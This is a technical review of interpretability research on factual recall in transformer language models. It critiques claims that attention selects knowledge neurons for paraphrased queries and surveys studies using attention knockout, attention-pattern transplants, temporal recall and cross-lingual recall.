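### Suppressing an answer and removing a fact

An edit can change a model's answer without touching the parameters that originally supplied it, so a successful edit shows only that the edited parameters can influence the answer, not that they stored the fact. If the edit doesn't change the answer to a paraphrase, the paraphrase may use other neurons, the edit may have been too weak, or the remaining neurons may have compensated for the change.

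To learn where a fact is stored from an edit, researchers need to compare edits in different places. They could edit the candidate neurons and random neurons in the same layers equally strongly, check that both edits work on the original wording, and then test them on paraphrases that weren't used to choose the neurons. If the candidate edit changes the answers to these paraphrases much more often, without changing other facts about the same subject or about similar subjects, the candidate neurons are probably part of a route that the wordings share. If it doesn't, and the random edit does no better, query localization becomes more plausible.

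For someone who wants to remove a fact, such as a person's address, the difference between suppression and removal matters more than the fact's exact location. An edit that stops the model from answering "Where does she live?" is of little use if the model still completes "Her home address is" correctly. Chen and colleagues' erasure results suggest this can easily happen when the neurons to edit are chosen using only one wording. Also editing the neurons found with other wordings helps, but in their experiments it badly damaged the model.

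ROME has the opposite weakness. It reaches most paraphrases, but may do so by writing a new answer over the old one. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the stage where a model looks up a fact from the later stage where it extracts the requested property. It proposes that edits to the lookup stage should be more robust, because an adversary might find another way to extract information that is still in the residual stream. On this view, it matters whether an edit stops the model from retrieving a fact, such as an address, or only from stating it.

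Testing a model's answers can't by itself show whether an edit changed a stored fact or only how the model retrieves it, however many wordings the tests include. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that current unlearning methods mostly change retrieval rather than the value vectors that store the knowledge. The team behind that evidence recommends examining the parameters as well as the behaviour, as Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) do in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*. In an ordinary model, you first need to know which parameters to examine. *LACUNA* fixes where the knowledge will be stored before the model sees the data, so researchers can check whether a method changes the right parameters. This can show that a method removes planted facts, but the method may not work on facts learned in ordinary training if those are stored differently.

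## What happens to the neurons when attention is suppressed

Query localization claims that paraphrases of a query depend on different neurons and that attention selects those neurons. The editing experiments concern the first claim. For the second, Chen and colleagues rely on one experiment, in which they weakened the model's larger attention scores while it answered a query. The query's knowledge neurons became less active, but the activity of the neurons found for its paraphrases hardly changed. This shows that the active neurons depend on attention, but it does not show that attention chooses among stored copies of the fact.

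### How the experiment worked

For a given prompt, every attention head has a table of scores. Each row belongs to a position that receives information, and each column to a position that the head can copy from. The sum of a column is therefore the total attention that one token receives in that head. Chen and colleagues call a column a "knowledge synapse" if its sum exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$u_{clh} > \tau, \qquad \text{where } u_{clh} = \sum_r A_{lh,rc} \quad \text{and} \quad \tau = \alpha\,\bar u$$

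Here $A_{lh,rc}$ is the score in row $r$ and column $c$ for head $h$ of layer $l$, $u_{clh}$ is the sum of column $c$ for that head, and $\bar u$ is the average of all column sums in the model. The scaling factor $\alpha$ is 0.3 for all three models.

The researchers then lowered the scores of all the synapses ("suppression") or raised them ("enhancement"), and measured two outcomes. The first was the relative change in the average activation of the query's knowledge neurons:

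$$\Delta \text{Value} = \pm\frac{\text{Value}_{\text{after}} - \text{Value}_{\text{before}}}{\text{Value}_{\text{before}}}$$

For suppression, the relative change is multiplied by −1, so a positive result always means a change in the expected direction. If suppression reduces the average activation from 2.0 to 1.5, the result is 0.25. The second outcome was the same measure for the probability of the correct answer.

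Chen and colleagues compared the query's own neurons with the neurons found for its paraphrases and with randomly chosen neurons that were not knowledge neurons (KNs). Only the query's own neurons changed much when attention was suppressed. The answer's probability also changed noticeably, and the pattern was the same for consistent and inconsistent facts. They conclude that attention "plays a role in selecting specific KNs for expressing knowledge". They present the results as charts and give no effect sizes or significance tests for this experiment in the text, even where they call a change significant.

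It is a little surprising that the paraphrases' neurons did not change for consistent facts. If paraphrases shared their neurons, both groups would contain the same neurons and should have changed together. They probably didn't because paraphrases share few neurons even for "consistent" facts, as the low consistency scores of these facts indicate.

### Most attention counts as a synapse

A token counts as a "knowledge synapse" in a given head if it receives more than 30 percent of the average amount of attention, which is a much lower threshold than the name suggests. The scores in each row add up to 1 and the table has as many columns as rows, so the average column sum is also 1. The threshold for a column sum, $\tau$, is always 0.3.

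Suppose that a prompt has four tokens, "Capital of Ireland:", and that one head has these scores:

| Receiving position | Capital | of | Ireland | : |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 1.0 | – | – | – |
| of | 0.8 | 0.2 | – | – |
| Ireland | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | – |
| : | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **Column sum** | **3.1** | **0.4** | **0.3** | **0.2** |

"Capital" and "of" are synapses, and "Ireland" narrowly misses the threshold. But the model predicts the answer at the colon, where this head puts 30 percent of its attention on "Ireland" and none on "of". The formula doesn't reflect this difference because it counts attention from every position equally, including positions that may have little to do with the answer.

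The formula also doesn't include the answer. It identifies a synapse by the attention it receives, whatever the head does with the information, whereas an attribution score, though flawed, measures how much a neuron affects the probability of "Dublin".

The low threshold also makes the intervention broad. Columns that don't qualify have sums of at most 0.3, compared with an average of 1, so together they receive at most 30 percent of the model's attention. The synapses therefore receive at least 70 percent on every prompt, and 87.5 percent in the example. Suppressing them weakens most of what attention does in every layer, so a drop in the probability of the right answer is unsurprising.

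The effect of suppression on a particular head depends on how much Chen and colleagues changed the scores and whether they rescaled each row afterwards to add up to 1, but they don't specify either. Suppose they halved the scores of the two synapses in the example. The colon's row would become 0.25, 0, 0.3 and 0.2. Without rescaling, the head would copy as much from "Ireland" as before and less from "Capital". With rescaling, the share for "Ireland" would rise from 0.3 to 0.4, so suppressing the synapses would strengthen the head's connection to the subject.

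### Why the first token receives so much attention

Early tokens have an advantage because every later position can attend to them, while the last token can receive attention only from itself. If a head divided its attention evenly among all the available positions, the column sums for four tokens would be 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25. Three of the four tokens would count as synapses, as would eight of the tokens in a ten-token sequence, even though such a head selects nothing.

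Trained models usually give the first token a disproportionately large share of attention, which is called an attention sink. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the first token sometimes receives 20 to 50 percent of all attention, even if it only marks the beginning of the text. The usual explanation is that a head's scores have to add up to 1 even when no token is relevant, so the unused attention goes to the first token, which is always available. The strength of the sink varies between heads. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, *Surgery* (2026) found a strong sink in the first head of layer 32 but a weak one in the first head of layer 1.

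*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the first token cannot receive information from any other token, because all the others come later. Llama models normally begin every prompt with the same marker, so the vector at that position is the same whether the question is about Ireland or France. A synapse there therefore cannot carry any information about the fact or the wording.

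Changing the attention to that marker can still affect the answer. *BOS Summary* (2026), which reviews research on sinks, cites one account in which sinks let a head do almost nothing, limiting how much information is mixed between tokens, and an analysis that found that the sink holds information that affects the output. Either way, suppressing the sink would disturb the model in general, not just its recall of one fact. An experiment meant to show that attention selects neurons should leave attention to the first token unchanged, or at least report the effect of changing it separately.

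### Three explanations of the result

Chen and colleagues explain their result by proposing that several sets of neurons could supply the answer and that attention selects which set becomes active. Suppressing attention would then remove the selected set's advantage. This explanation fits the data and isn't far-fetched, since people can build models in which attention selects neurons this way, but two less ambitious explanations also fit.

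One possible explanation is that attention simply supplies the input the neurons need. A neuron that detects "Ireland, capital wanted" at the end of a prompt can respond only if attention has brought "Ireland" there. Weakening attention therefore weakens the neuron's input, even if that neuron alone holds the fact.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) shows this division of labor in a simpler task, assembling a word that is split into more than one token. The researchers compared cases where the model succeeded and failed, and copied internal values from one to the other. When the two words had the same first token, copying the output of attention in layer 1 closed 1 percent of the gap, while copying that of the feed-forward part closed 53 percent. Attention mattered much more when the first tokens differed. The paper concludes that attention carries information between positions and the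 feed-forward part combines it with what is already there. In this account, attention affects what the neurons do without choosing between stored copies.

The other explanation is that barely active neurons have little room to change. The query's own neurons are active almost by definition, because switching off a neuron already at zero has no effect, so its attribution score is zero. The paraphrases' neurons may be inactive on this query, and the counts of active neurons by Geva and colleagues suggest that many of the random neurons may be too.

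A small calculation shows how the two explanations can produce the whole pattern together. Suppose a neuron's activation is

$$f(b + s \cdot a)$$

where $a$ is the part of its input that comes from attention, $b$ is the rest, $s$ is the strength of attention (normally 1), and $f$ replaces negative numbers with zero. One neuron has $b = -1$ and $a = 3$, and another has $b = -1$ and $a = -2$.

| Strength of attention | First neuron | Second neuron |
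|---|---|---|
| Halved ($s = 0.5$) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Normal ($s = 1$) | 2 | 0 |
| Doubled ($s = 2$) | 5 | 0 |

The first neuron behaves like the query's own knowledge neurons and the second like those in the comparison groups. Nothing in the example requires a second copy of the fact, and where attention goes never changes. (Llama's neurons use a smoother function with an additional factor, so this holds only roughly for them.)

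The comparison with random neurons rules out the possibility that suppression reduced the activity of all neurons by the same proportion, because the random group's average should then have fallen too. But it is only weak evidence about whether attention affects knowledge neurons more than other active neurons. Testing that would require random neurons that were about as active as the knowledge neurons before the intervention.

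The paraphrases' neurons are a more relevant comparison, since attention is supposed to select between them and the query's own. Their lack of change could mean that attention specifically supports the query's own neurons, or that the paraphrases' neurons were inactive to begin with, as in Chen and colleagues' schematic example.

Measuring relative changes partly addresses the objection about inactive neurons. A fall from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as a fall from 2 to 1, so a weakly active group could in principle show a large effect. This doesn't help with neurons at zero, and a group's relative change becomes unreliable when its average is close to zero. Chen and colleagues also plotted the average activations themselves for every fact in Llama 3 8B, but differences among barely active neurons would be hard to see in such a plot.

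The effect on the answer's probability doesn't distinguish between the explanations either. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes an account of recall in which attention passes on the relation and later extracts the requested property. Knockout studies, which block attention between chosen positions, support this account. If it is correct, suppressing attention would lower the answer's probability whether or not attention selects any neurons.

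The main problem is that the experiment changed how strongly the model attended to certain tokens, but didn't substitute the attention pattern from another wording of the question. If attention selects neurons, that substitution should activate a different set, which can't be tested by strengthening or weakening the existing pattern.

### The saturation argument

Enhancing the synapses changed the answer's probability much less than suppressing them did. Chen and colleagues take this as further evidence for selection, arguing that attention has already selected the right neurons in a normal run, so more attention cannot improve the selection. They call this a "saturation" effect and write that it "proves that the attention module plays a selective role rather than a storage role". According to Chen's conference slides, the neurons' activations also changed less under enhancement.

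The difference has simpler explanations. A probability cannot exceed 1, so an answer that starts at 0.6 can rise by at most 67 percent but fall by 100 percent. At 0.9, the largest possible rise is 11 percent. This limit matters less for facts the model barely knows. Attention scores may have a similar limit. If the researchers rescaled each row to sum to 1, a token with 80 percent of a head's attention could gain at most a quarter more but lose all of it.

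More fundamentally, a component that stores a fact can saturate as easily as one that selects it. If a neuron already makes "Dublin" almost certain, doubling its activation will add little, while removing it may make "Dublin" much less likely. The same is true of a component that supplies input. This asymmetry is therefore not evidence that attention selects facts rather than storing them, although there are other good reasons to doubt that attention alone stores them.

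### Giving one wording the attention pattern of another

A better test would transplant attention from one paraphrase to another. Take two wordings of a fact, each with its own knowledge neurons. Run the model on the second wording and save every head's attention scores. Then run it on the first wording, but make each head use the saved scores. At position $i$, a head would add

$$W_O \sum_j A^{(2)}_{ij}\, W_V\, x^{(1)}_j$$

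to the residual stream. The scores $A^{(2)}$ come from the second wording, while the vectors $x^{(1)}$ still come from the run on the first. If the attention pattern selects the neurons, the second wording's neurons should become active and the first wording's should become less so.

The prompts "Christoph Ahlhaus, who has the position of" and "Christoph Ahlhaus, who holds the position of" in Chen's slides are a suitable pair. They differ by only one word, so their positions should line up, and they gave different neurons for the same fact. Most paraphrases differ in length or word order. For those, one could transplant only the attention from the final position to the subject's name.

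If the second wording's neurons stayed inactive, that would mean attention patterns alone don't select them. The neurons might be responding to the words themselves, such as "holds", which attention delivers to them. If the neurons became active, this would support selection by attention much more directly than the suppression experiment does, but it still wouldn't show that they hold a copy of the fact. To test that, one could also disable the first wording's neurons and see whether the model still gave the right answer.

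As of October 2026, no one appears to have published this test with paraphrases and individual neurons. The closest experiment is in an appendix to *Look Before You Leap*, by Variengien and Winsor (2023). They gave Pythia-2.8b short stories, each followed by a question. In one test, the question was about the season in which the story takes place. They replaced every head's attention to the story with its attention from a run in which the same story was followed by a question about the main character's name.

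The swap mostly removed the old answer but only partly produced the new one. The season's average probability fell from 0.51 to 0.06, but the name's reached only 0.14. When Variengien and Winsor instead replaced the whole residual stream at the final position in a middle layer, using a prompt that asked for the name, the name's probability reached 0.69. After the attention swap, the feed-forward layers also contributed 26 percent less to the name than they do when the prompt asks for it, compared with 5 percent more after the fuller replacement. Variengien and Winsor speculate that these layers still had access to the original question and counteracted the mismatched answer, but did not test this.

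These results are modest evidence against the idea that attention patterns alone determine what the feed-forward layers do. The swap covered only attention to the story, so information about the original question could still reach the final position. The answers were also in the prompt rather than in the model's parameters, and the two questions asked for different things. By one measure, the swap did about as well as the fuller replacement. The heads and feed-forward layers that contributed most after the swap overlapped by 56 percent with those for a genuine question about the name, compared with 57 percent after the fuller replacement.

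Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case for selection in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading passage, and looked at cases where the passage changed a correct answer to a wrong one. For one head in layer 17 of Llama 3, they replaced only the attention pattern with the one from the run without the passage. This raised the probability of the correct option by 42.1 percent on average, almost as much as replacing the head's entire output (47.3 percent).

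Sun and colleagues also found that the head copies whichever option it attends to, so attention does choose between alternatives here. But those alternatives are written in the prompt, and feed-forward layers influenced the choice much less than a few attention heads did. The experiment shows that transplanting an attention pattern can change an answer, which makes the test with paraphrases look feasible. It doesn't show whether attention chooses between sets of neurons that hold the same fact.

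*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) swapped attention patterns between two versions of the same model while keeping the prompts identical. It replaced the patterns of all heads in chosen layers and measured how far one version's response to cues in the prompt transferred to the other. Swapping the middle layers gave transfer scores of 0.61 to 0.73, while ten comparison sets that avoided the layers of interest gave scores between −0.29 and 0.14. As a control, a model given its own patterns produced its normal output. A test with paraphrases would need the same control, along with a swap from a different fact in the same wording, to show that any newly active neurons depend on the second wording's attention rather than on the disturbance caused by replacing attention.

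## How attention reads out a fact when the question changes

Chen and colleagues changed the strength of attention without tracing what information it carried. Other researchers have traced this information by blocking attention between chosen words and checking how much worse the answer gets. Their results show fairly clearly that attention helps determine which answer a model gives, but they show much less about paraphrases, because most of the experiments changed something other than the wording of the question.

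### Three ways to change a question

A question can change in at least three ways:

- **Relation:** "The capital of Ireland is" becomes "The currency of Ireland is", and the answer changes from Dublin to the euro.
- **Condition:** "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" becomes "In 2020, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", and the answer changes from Real Madrid to Juventus.
- **Wording:** "The capital of Ireland is" becomes "Ireland's capital city is", and the answer is still Dublin.

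Changing the relation or year in a question changes the correct answer, so something inside the model has to change even if every fact has exactly one location. A change in attention in these cases is therefore not evidence for query localization. Only rewording the question tests query localization directly, because the fact stays the same. Changing the relation or year still shows what kinds of selection attention can perform.

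### Tracing recall with attention knockout

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known account of how attention contributes to recall. The team tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts from CounterFact that the model completed correctly.

Their main method, attention knockout, stops one position from receiving information from another in chosen layers. Every head first computes raw scores and then applies a function called softmax, which turns each row into positive numbers that add up to 1. Before softmax, the model adds a table $M$ to the raw scores, normally to block attention to later words. To stop position $r$ from attending to position $c$ in layer $\ell$, the researchers set

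$$M^{\ell,j}_{rc} = -\infty \quad \text{for every head } j$$

Softmax turns this entry into zero and divides its share among the other positions. In the earlier example, "Capital of Ireland:", the colon's attention scores for the four tokens were 0.5, 0, 0.3 and 0.2. Blocking "Ireland" changes them to 0.71, 0, 0 and 0.29. Unlike suppressing "knowledge synapses", this method specifies both where information comes from and where it goes.

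Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position of the prompt to either the subject or all the other words, which express the relation. They did this in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60 percent. Blocking the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45 percent. The relation therefore seems to reach the last position before the subject does. This order was the same when the prompts arranged subject and relation differently.

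The team then converted the vector at the subject's last token into a ranking of the vocabulary to see what information the model had gathered there. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". Across many subjects, they counted how many of the top 50 tokens also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent. In GPT-2 XL's initial token vectors it averaged 19.3 percent, even when they used the highest-scoring token in each name, so the layers must have added much of the information. The team also switched off the feed-forward and attention updates at the subject's last token, ten layers at a time, and the results suggested that the early feed-forward layers were the main source of this information.

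The resulting account has three steps:

1. Early feed-forward layers add many properties of the subject to the vector at its last token. Geva and colleagues call this enrichment.
2. Attention carries information about the relation to the last position.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use that information to extract the requested property from the subject's vector.

The team observed this kind of extraction in about 70 percent of predictions. They also found that the attention heads' matrices often map a subject to the right property, which suggests that attention parameters hold part of the information. This fits poorly with the idea that a fact is stored in a few feed-forward neurons.

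Attention knockout measures only direct transfers to the last position, so it can miss information that travels through a word in between. Also, when a prompt begins with the subject, blocking the subject blocks the first token, which is the usual attention sink. Some of the 60 percent drop could come from the general disruption this causes.

Different types of models may also store facts in different places. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the importance of early feed-forward layers in GPT-based models but found that factual associations in Qwen-based models were concentrated more in attention.

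### Choosing a property and choosing neurons

In the three-step account, attention selects a property from an enriched vector. This differs from query localization, which requires attention to select which MLP neurons fire.

Suppose the vector at "Ireland" has two components, one for Dublin and one for the euro, each of strength 1. One head's matrices copy only capitals, and another's copy only currencies. When the question asks for a capital, the first head gives "Ireland" a score of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.1, so the last position receives 0.8 of Dublin and 0.1 of the euro. When the question asks for a currency, the scores and the result are reversed. Attention determines the answer here, but the neurons that wrote both components into Ireland's vector may have behaved the same way both times.

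If the subject comes first, the neurons at its position must do the same thing whatever the question, because no position receives information from later words. So if two paraphrases begin with "Ireland" and enrichment supplies "Dublin", the same neurons supply it both times. Different neurons could supply it when the relation comes before the subject.

This could explain part of the disagreement about knowledge neurons. Dai and colleagues scored neurons at the blank, which in a left-to-right model corresponds to the end of the prompt. If Chen and colleagues also compared sets of neurons from the end of the prompt, their comparison left out the neurons that enrich the subject. A fact could then have fixed neurons at the subject's position, but different neurons at the end of the prompt depending on the wording. Scoring the two positions separately would show whether this happens.

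The two kinds of selection are connected, because different neurons will probably fire at the last position if attention brings "Dublin" there rather than "euro". But those neurons may only pass on an answer that other neurons have already retrieved.

### An answer from several contributions

*Summing Up the Facts* found that extraction is less precise than in the three-step account. The study mainly examined Pythia-2.8b, using 106 handwritten prompts about ten relations. It measured how much each component directly raises or lowers the score of each word in the vocabulary. Because a head's output is a sum over the positions it copies from, the study could also separate the subject's contribution to that output from the relation words' contribution.

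The study called an attention head a subject head if, averaged over the prompts for a relation, the subject contributed more than ten times as much to the correct answer as the relation words did. It called a head a relation head if the reverse was true, and called the rest mixed.

Subject heads often extract a property that doesn't answer the question. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still substantially promotes "basketball". Relation heads instead promote many answers of the right kind, such as a range of countries, largely regardless of the subject. The feed-forward layers at the last position also promote many such answers without favouring the correct one.

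The correct answer ranks first because the subject and the kind of answer requested both raise its score. When the prompt asked which country the Eiffel Tower is in, "France" came first, "Belgium" second and "Paris" third. France is both a country and connected to the tower, while Belgium is only a country and Paris is only connected to the tower.

The study illustrates the principle with a model that must recognize numbers divisible by 6. One component adds a point if the number is divisible by 2, another adds a point if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The total is 0.5 for 12 and −0.5 for 4. It is positive only for multiples of 6, although neither component detects them on its own.

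This kind of recall needs less selection than query localization implies. A head that promotes "basketball" after a question about countries evidently doesn't require a question about sports to do so. Some selection still occurs, since the attention of subject heads sometimes depends on the relation in the question.

The result also suggests another reason paraphrases might have different knowledge neurons. "Capital of" and "seat of government in" might activate different neurons that promote capitals in general, while the model extracts the same information from "Ireland".

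This is only a possibility, because the study examined whole feed-forward layers rather than individual neurons and left paraphrases to future work. The study also describes the boundaries between its types of attention head as somewhat arbitrary. Preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

### Questions with several answers

Some questions have several correct answers, so a model that lists them has to give a different one each time. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, found that models do this by promoting all the answers and then suppressing the ones they have already given. This differs from activating a new set of neurons for each item on the list.

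One study tested Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct by requesting three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. It analysed only lists with three correct answers, which Llama produced for 72.6 percent of the countries but 12.6 percent of the artists and 14.6 percent of the actors.

At each step, the feed-forward layers at the last position promoted all three answers that the model would give. From about layer 28 of 32, attention to the earlier answers lowered their scores, and the feed-forward layers lowered them further. For example, the feed-forward layers still promoted "Beijing", the model's first answer, while it was choosing a second Chinese city, and later layers counteracted this.

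Attention in the middle layers mainly copied the subject's name, rather than the answers, to the last position. When Yan and Jia blocked attention to the subject, the feed-forward layers promoted the answers less. This fits one of the simpler explanations of Chen and colleagues' suppression experiment, that attention supplies the input the neurons need. It differs from the three-step account, in which attention extracts the answer itself, though less so for cities, where attention promoted the answers more clearly.

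Yan and Jia acknowledge that they could not distinguish layers that recall an answer from layers that amplify an answer already in the residual stream. They also used only one prompt template for each combination of model and dataset, so they did not test different wordings. Because they measured the output of whole layers, different neurons could have produced similar outputs at each step.

### When the answer depends on the year

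*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) studies facts that change over time, such as which club a footballer plays for. To recall such a fact, a model has to choose among several stored answers, but these are different facts rather than copies of the same one.

The team used four models with seven to eight billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Ministral and a version of Llama trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. The facts came from TempLAMA, a dataset covering 2010 to 2020. Every question had the form "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" and followed five completed examples about other people or organizations, relations and years. The team kept a subject and relation only if the model gave correct and different answers for at least two of those years.

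#### Two routes for the year

Niwa and colleagues first used attention knockout to find where the year matters. The correct answer's probability fell when they stopped the subject's tokens from attending to the year in the early and middle layers, or stopped the last position from attending to it from the middle layers onward. The relation words mattered much less. The team therefore describes two routes for information about the year, one through the subject's vector and one directly to the last position.

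One experiment tested the route through the subject by running the same question with two different years and copying the vector at the subject's last token from the first year's run into the second's. This raised the score of the first year's answer and lowered that of the second year's, while the scores of answers for other years hardly changed.

The copied vector might have contained only the year, so the researchers used other subjects to estimate the general effect of changing the year. Adding this effect recovered at most 10 percent of the difference in scores between the two questions, while the copied vector recovered 24 to 38 percent, depending on the model. Most of the copied vector's effect was therefore specific to the subject.

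A condition stated before the subject can therefore affect the enrichment step, so that the subject's vector already favours the club for the right year by the time attention extracts the answer. Relation words before the subject, and their exact wording, might have a similar effect. The experiment did not identify which neurons caused the change.

#### Changing the relation and changing the year

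Niwa and colleagues next asked what determines which heads extract information from the subject's vector. They compared two changes to a question. A relation swap replaced, for example, "played for" with "was attending", and a year swap changed only the year.

Let $\alpha_{\ell h}(x)$ be the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays from the last position to the subject's last token in prompt $x$. Dividing by the total over all heads in the layer gives each head's share:

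$$\pi_{\ell h}(x) = \frac{\alpha_{\ell h}(x)}{\sum_j \alpha_{\ell j}(x)}$$

The distance between two prompts is half the sum of the absolute differences in these shares:

$$D^{(\ell)}_{\text{head}}(x,x') = \frac{1}{2}\sum_h \left|\pi_{\ell h}(x) - \pi_{\ell h}(x')\right|$$

A distance of 0 means that the heads have the same shares in both prompts, and a distance of 1 means that completely different heads attend to the subject. Here is an invented layer with four heads:

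| Prompt | Attention to the subject | Shares | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | – |
| New year | 0.3, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 |
| New relation | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0 | 0.45 |

Changing the year halves the attention to the subject but does not change the shares, so the distance is zero. Changing the relation replaces the first head with the third, which gives a distance of 0.45.

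In every layer of all four models, the relation swap produced a larger distance than the year swap. Niwa and colleagues conclude that the relation changes how information extraction is distributed across heads. This is good evidence that attention responds to the question, but swapping "played for" with "was attending" changes both the relation and the wording, so the result does not separate their effects. The words after the subject include the one at the last position, from which the heads attend, so changing them could easily alter attention more than changing a year near the start of the prompt.

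A third swap, replacing "played for" with a phrase that means the same, would help to separate the two, but Niwa and colleagues did not include one. If the distance were small, the heads would be responding mainly to the relation. If it were as large as for a new relation, they would be responding to the wording, as query localization suggests.

#### Disabling the relation-sensitive heads

A head can change its attention without affecting the answer, so the team also tested which heads matter. They gave each head a relation-sensitivity score, which is the average change in its attention to the subject after a relation swap minus the average change after a year swap:

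$$s_{\ell h} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left|\alpha^{\text{base}}_{\ell h} - \alpha^{\text{rel}}_{\ell h}\right| - \left|\alpha^{\text{base}}_{\ell h} - \alpha^{\text{time}}_{\ell h}\right|\right]$$

If a head's attention changes by 0.3 with a new relation and by 0.05 with a new year, it scores 0.25, the difference between the two. The researchers chose the 10 percent of heads with the highest scores on four fifths of the data and tested them on the remaining fifth. They removed only what each head copied from the subject's last token to the last position, and left the rest of its output intact. They then counted how often the model's top prediction changed from the correct token to another.

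This happened in about 63 percent of prompts for Llama, 52 percent for both Qwen and Ministral, and 67 percent for the DeepSeek model. In one control, removing the same contribution from the heads most sensitive to the year changed only 2 to 5 percent of predictions. In the other, removing it from random heads in the same layers, matched for the size of their contributions, changed 8 to 12 percent.

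The first control is rather weak, because heads that seldom attend much to the subject have little of that attention to remove. The second addresses this problem, though perhaps not completely. Its random heads came from those the researchers had not selected, so if the selected heads contributed the most in their layer, no equally strong head was left for comparison. Still, a gap of 40 percentage points or more is hard to attribute to imperfect matching alone.

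The heads that adjust their attention to the question therefore matter for the answer. The experiment removed what attention copies from the subject's vector but did not measure which MLP neurons fired, so it supports the idea that attention selects content, but doesn't show whether attention also selects neurons.

#### The direct route and how the routes combine

On the direct route, from the year to the last position, attention comes closer to selecting neurons. Niwa and colleagues compared what the last position receives from the year in two runs with different years, then added the difference to the second run. This recovered 37 to 49 percent of the difference in scores between the two answers. When they held the feed-forward outputs at the last position fixed, the recovery fell to 1 percent or less. Attention therefore brings information about the year to the last position, but feed-forward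 layers have to turn it into a higher score for the right club.

This is roughly the arrangement Chen and colleagues describe, except that here the feed-forward layers respond to a real difference in the question. The result doesn't show whether 2010 and 2020 activate separate neurons or the same neurons to different degrees, because the researchers held whole layers fixed.

The effects of the two routes roughly add up, as the different contributions do in *Summing Up the Facts*. The researchers measured the correct answer's lead over a competing one when only one route could use the year and when both could. The sum of the separate gains was within 5 percent of the combined gain in three models and 7 percent below it in the DeepSeek model. In 73 to 82 percent of the cases where at least one route helped on its own, both did. Weakening the route through the subject did not make the direct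 route stronger, so the direct route does not seem to be a backup that activates only when the other fails.

The route through the subject supplied 64 to 75 percent of the gain for questions about the position a person held, but only 20 to 46 percent for questions about sports teams. Recall does depend on the query in this sense, though the comparison is between relations rather than different wordings of the same question. Niwa and colleagues limit their claims to English prompts in this one format, with the year always before the subject.

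### The same relation in varied wordings

Most of these studies used fixed templates, but Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, used varied sentences. They gave the model a sentence with the names of two people or things blanked out and had it fill in the names. They recorded what each attention head added to the residual stream just before the second name.

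They used these records to train a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies its inputs by learned weights and adds them up. After training on five examples of each of five relations, the probe had to identify which relation a sentence expressed. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was right 91.09 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. When the probe could use only what each head copied from the first name's last token, accuracy fell to 64.59 percent.

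The lower figure is still well above chance, which fits the finding that the relation affects how heads extract information from the subject. The higher figure shows that the heads' outputs have something in common across different wordings of a relation. If every wording used entirely separate heads, a probe trained on five sentences should have done poorly on new ones.

This is only indirect evidence about paraphrases, because the sentences also differed in the people and things they mentioned. Two sentences about one relation could share heads that identify the relation and still depend on different neurons for the fact. A probe can also find information that the model never uses, and Popovič and Färber caution that their analysis explains the probe's decisions rather than the model's computation.

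The common signal was also weaker for some relations. When the probe had to distinguish 16 relations, its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false identifications, was 99.24 percent for the constellation a star belongs to but 39.76 percent for "part of". The researchers suspected that the probe might rely on characteristic words such as "bridge", but only 5 to 8 percent of its errors clearly fit that explanation.

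### The same fact in another language

Translating a question keeps the fact the same but changes nearly all the words, and the answer has to be in another language. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.2 3B on 477 facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. The model answered only 21.3 percent of the non-English prompts correctly.

After every layer, the researchers converted the vector at the last position into a ranking of the vocabulary. When the model answered correctly, the English answer typically ranked first around layer 21, and the word in the prompt's language overtook it in the last few layers. In 21.7 percent of the failures, the correct English answer ranked first at layer 21, so the model evidently failed to translate it.

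Lu and colleagues tested whether other languages use the same heads as English by disabling the five most important heads for each relation in English. Accuracy dropped considerably on non-English prompts that the model had answered correctly, but there was little or no change on those it had answered incorrectly. They infer that a correct answer in Japanese relies on the heads used in English, and that many failures occur because the prompt does not engage those heads.

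There were also signs of a problem earlier, in layer 16. A word for the relation, such as "religion", ranked first at the last position for 43.30 percent of English prompts but only 32.65 percent of non-English prompts.

The researchers then tried to engage the English heads. They averaged the model's activations over many prompts that included five solved examples, and added this average in layer 3 when the model answered a new prompt without examples. With this adjustment, disabling the English heads lowered performance on prompts where disabling them had previously made little difference. Combined with a second adjustment that improved translation, it raised accuracy by an average of 19.04 percentage points. Because the first adjustment was averaged over all relations and languages, it probably helped the model use information it already had rather than supplying individual answers.

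These results suggest that different wordings share a mechanism for recalling a fact, and that an unfamiliar wording sometimes fails to activate it. If Japanese prompts instead used a separate copy of the fact with its own route to the answer, disabling heads important for English should have had little effect on recall in Japanese. English paraphrases could also sometimes fail to activate the shared mechanism, and their knowledge neurons would then differ most where the model recalls the fact poorly.

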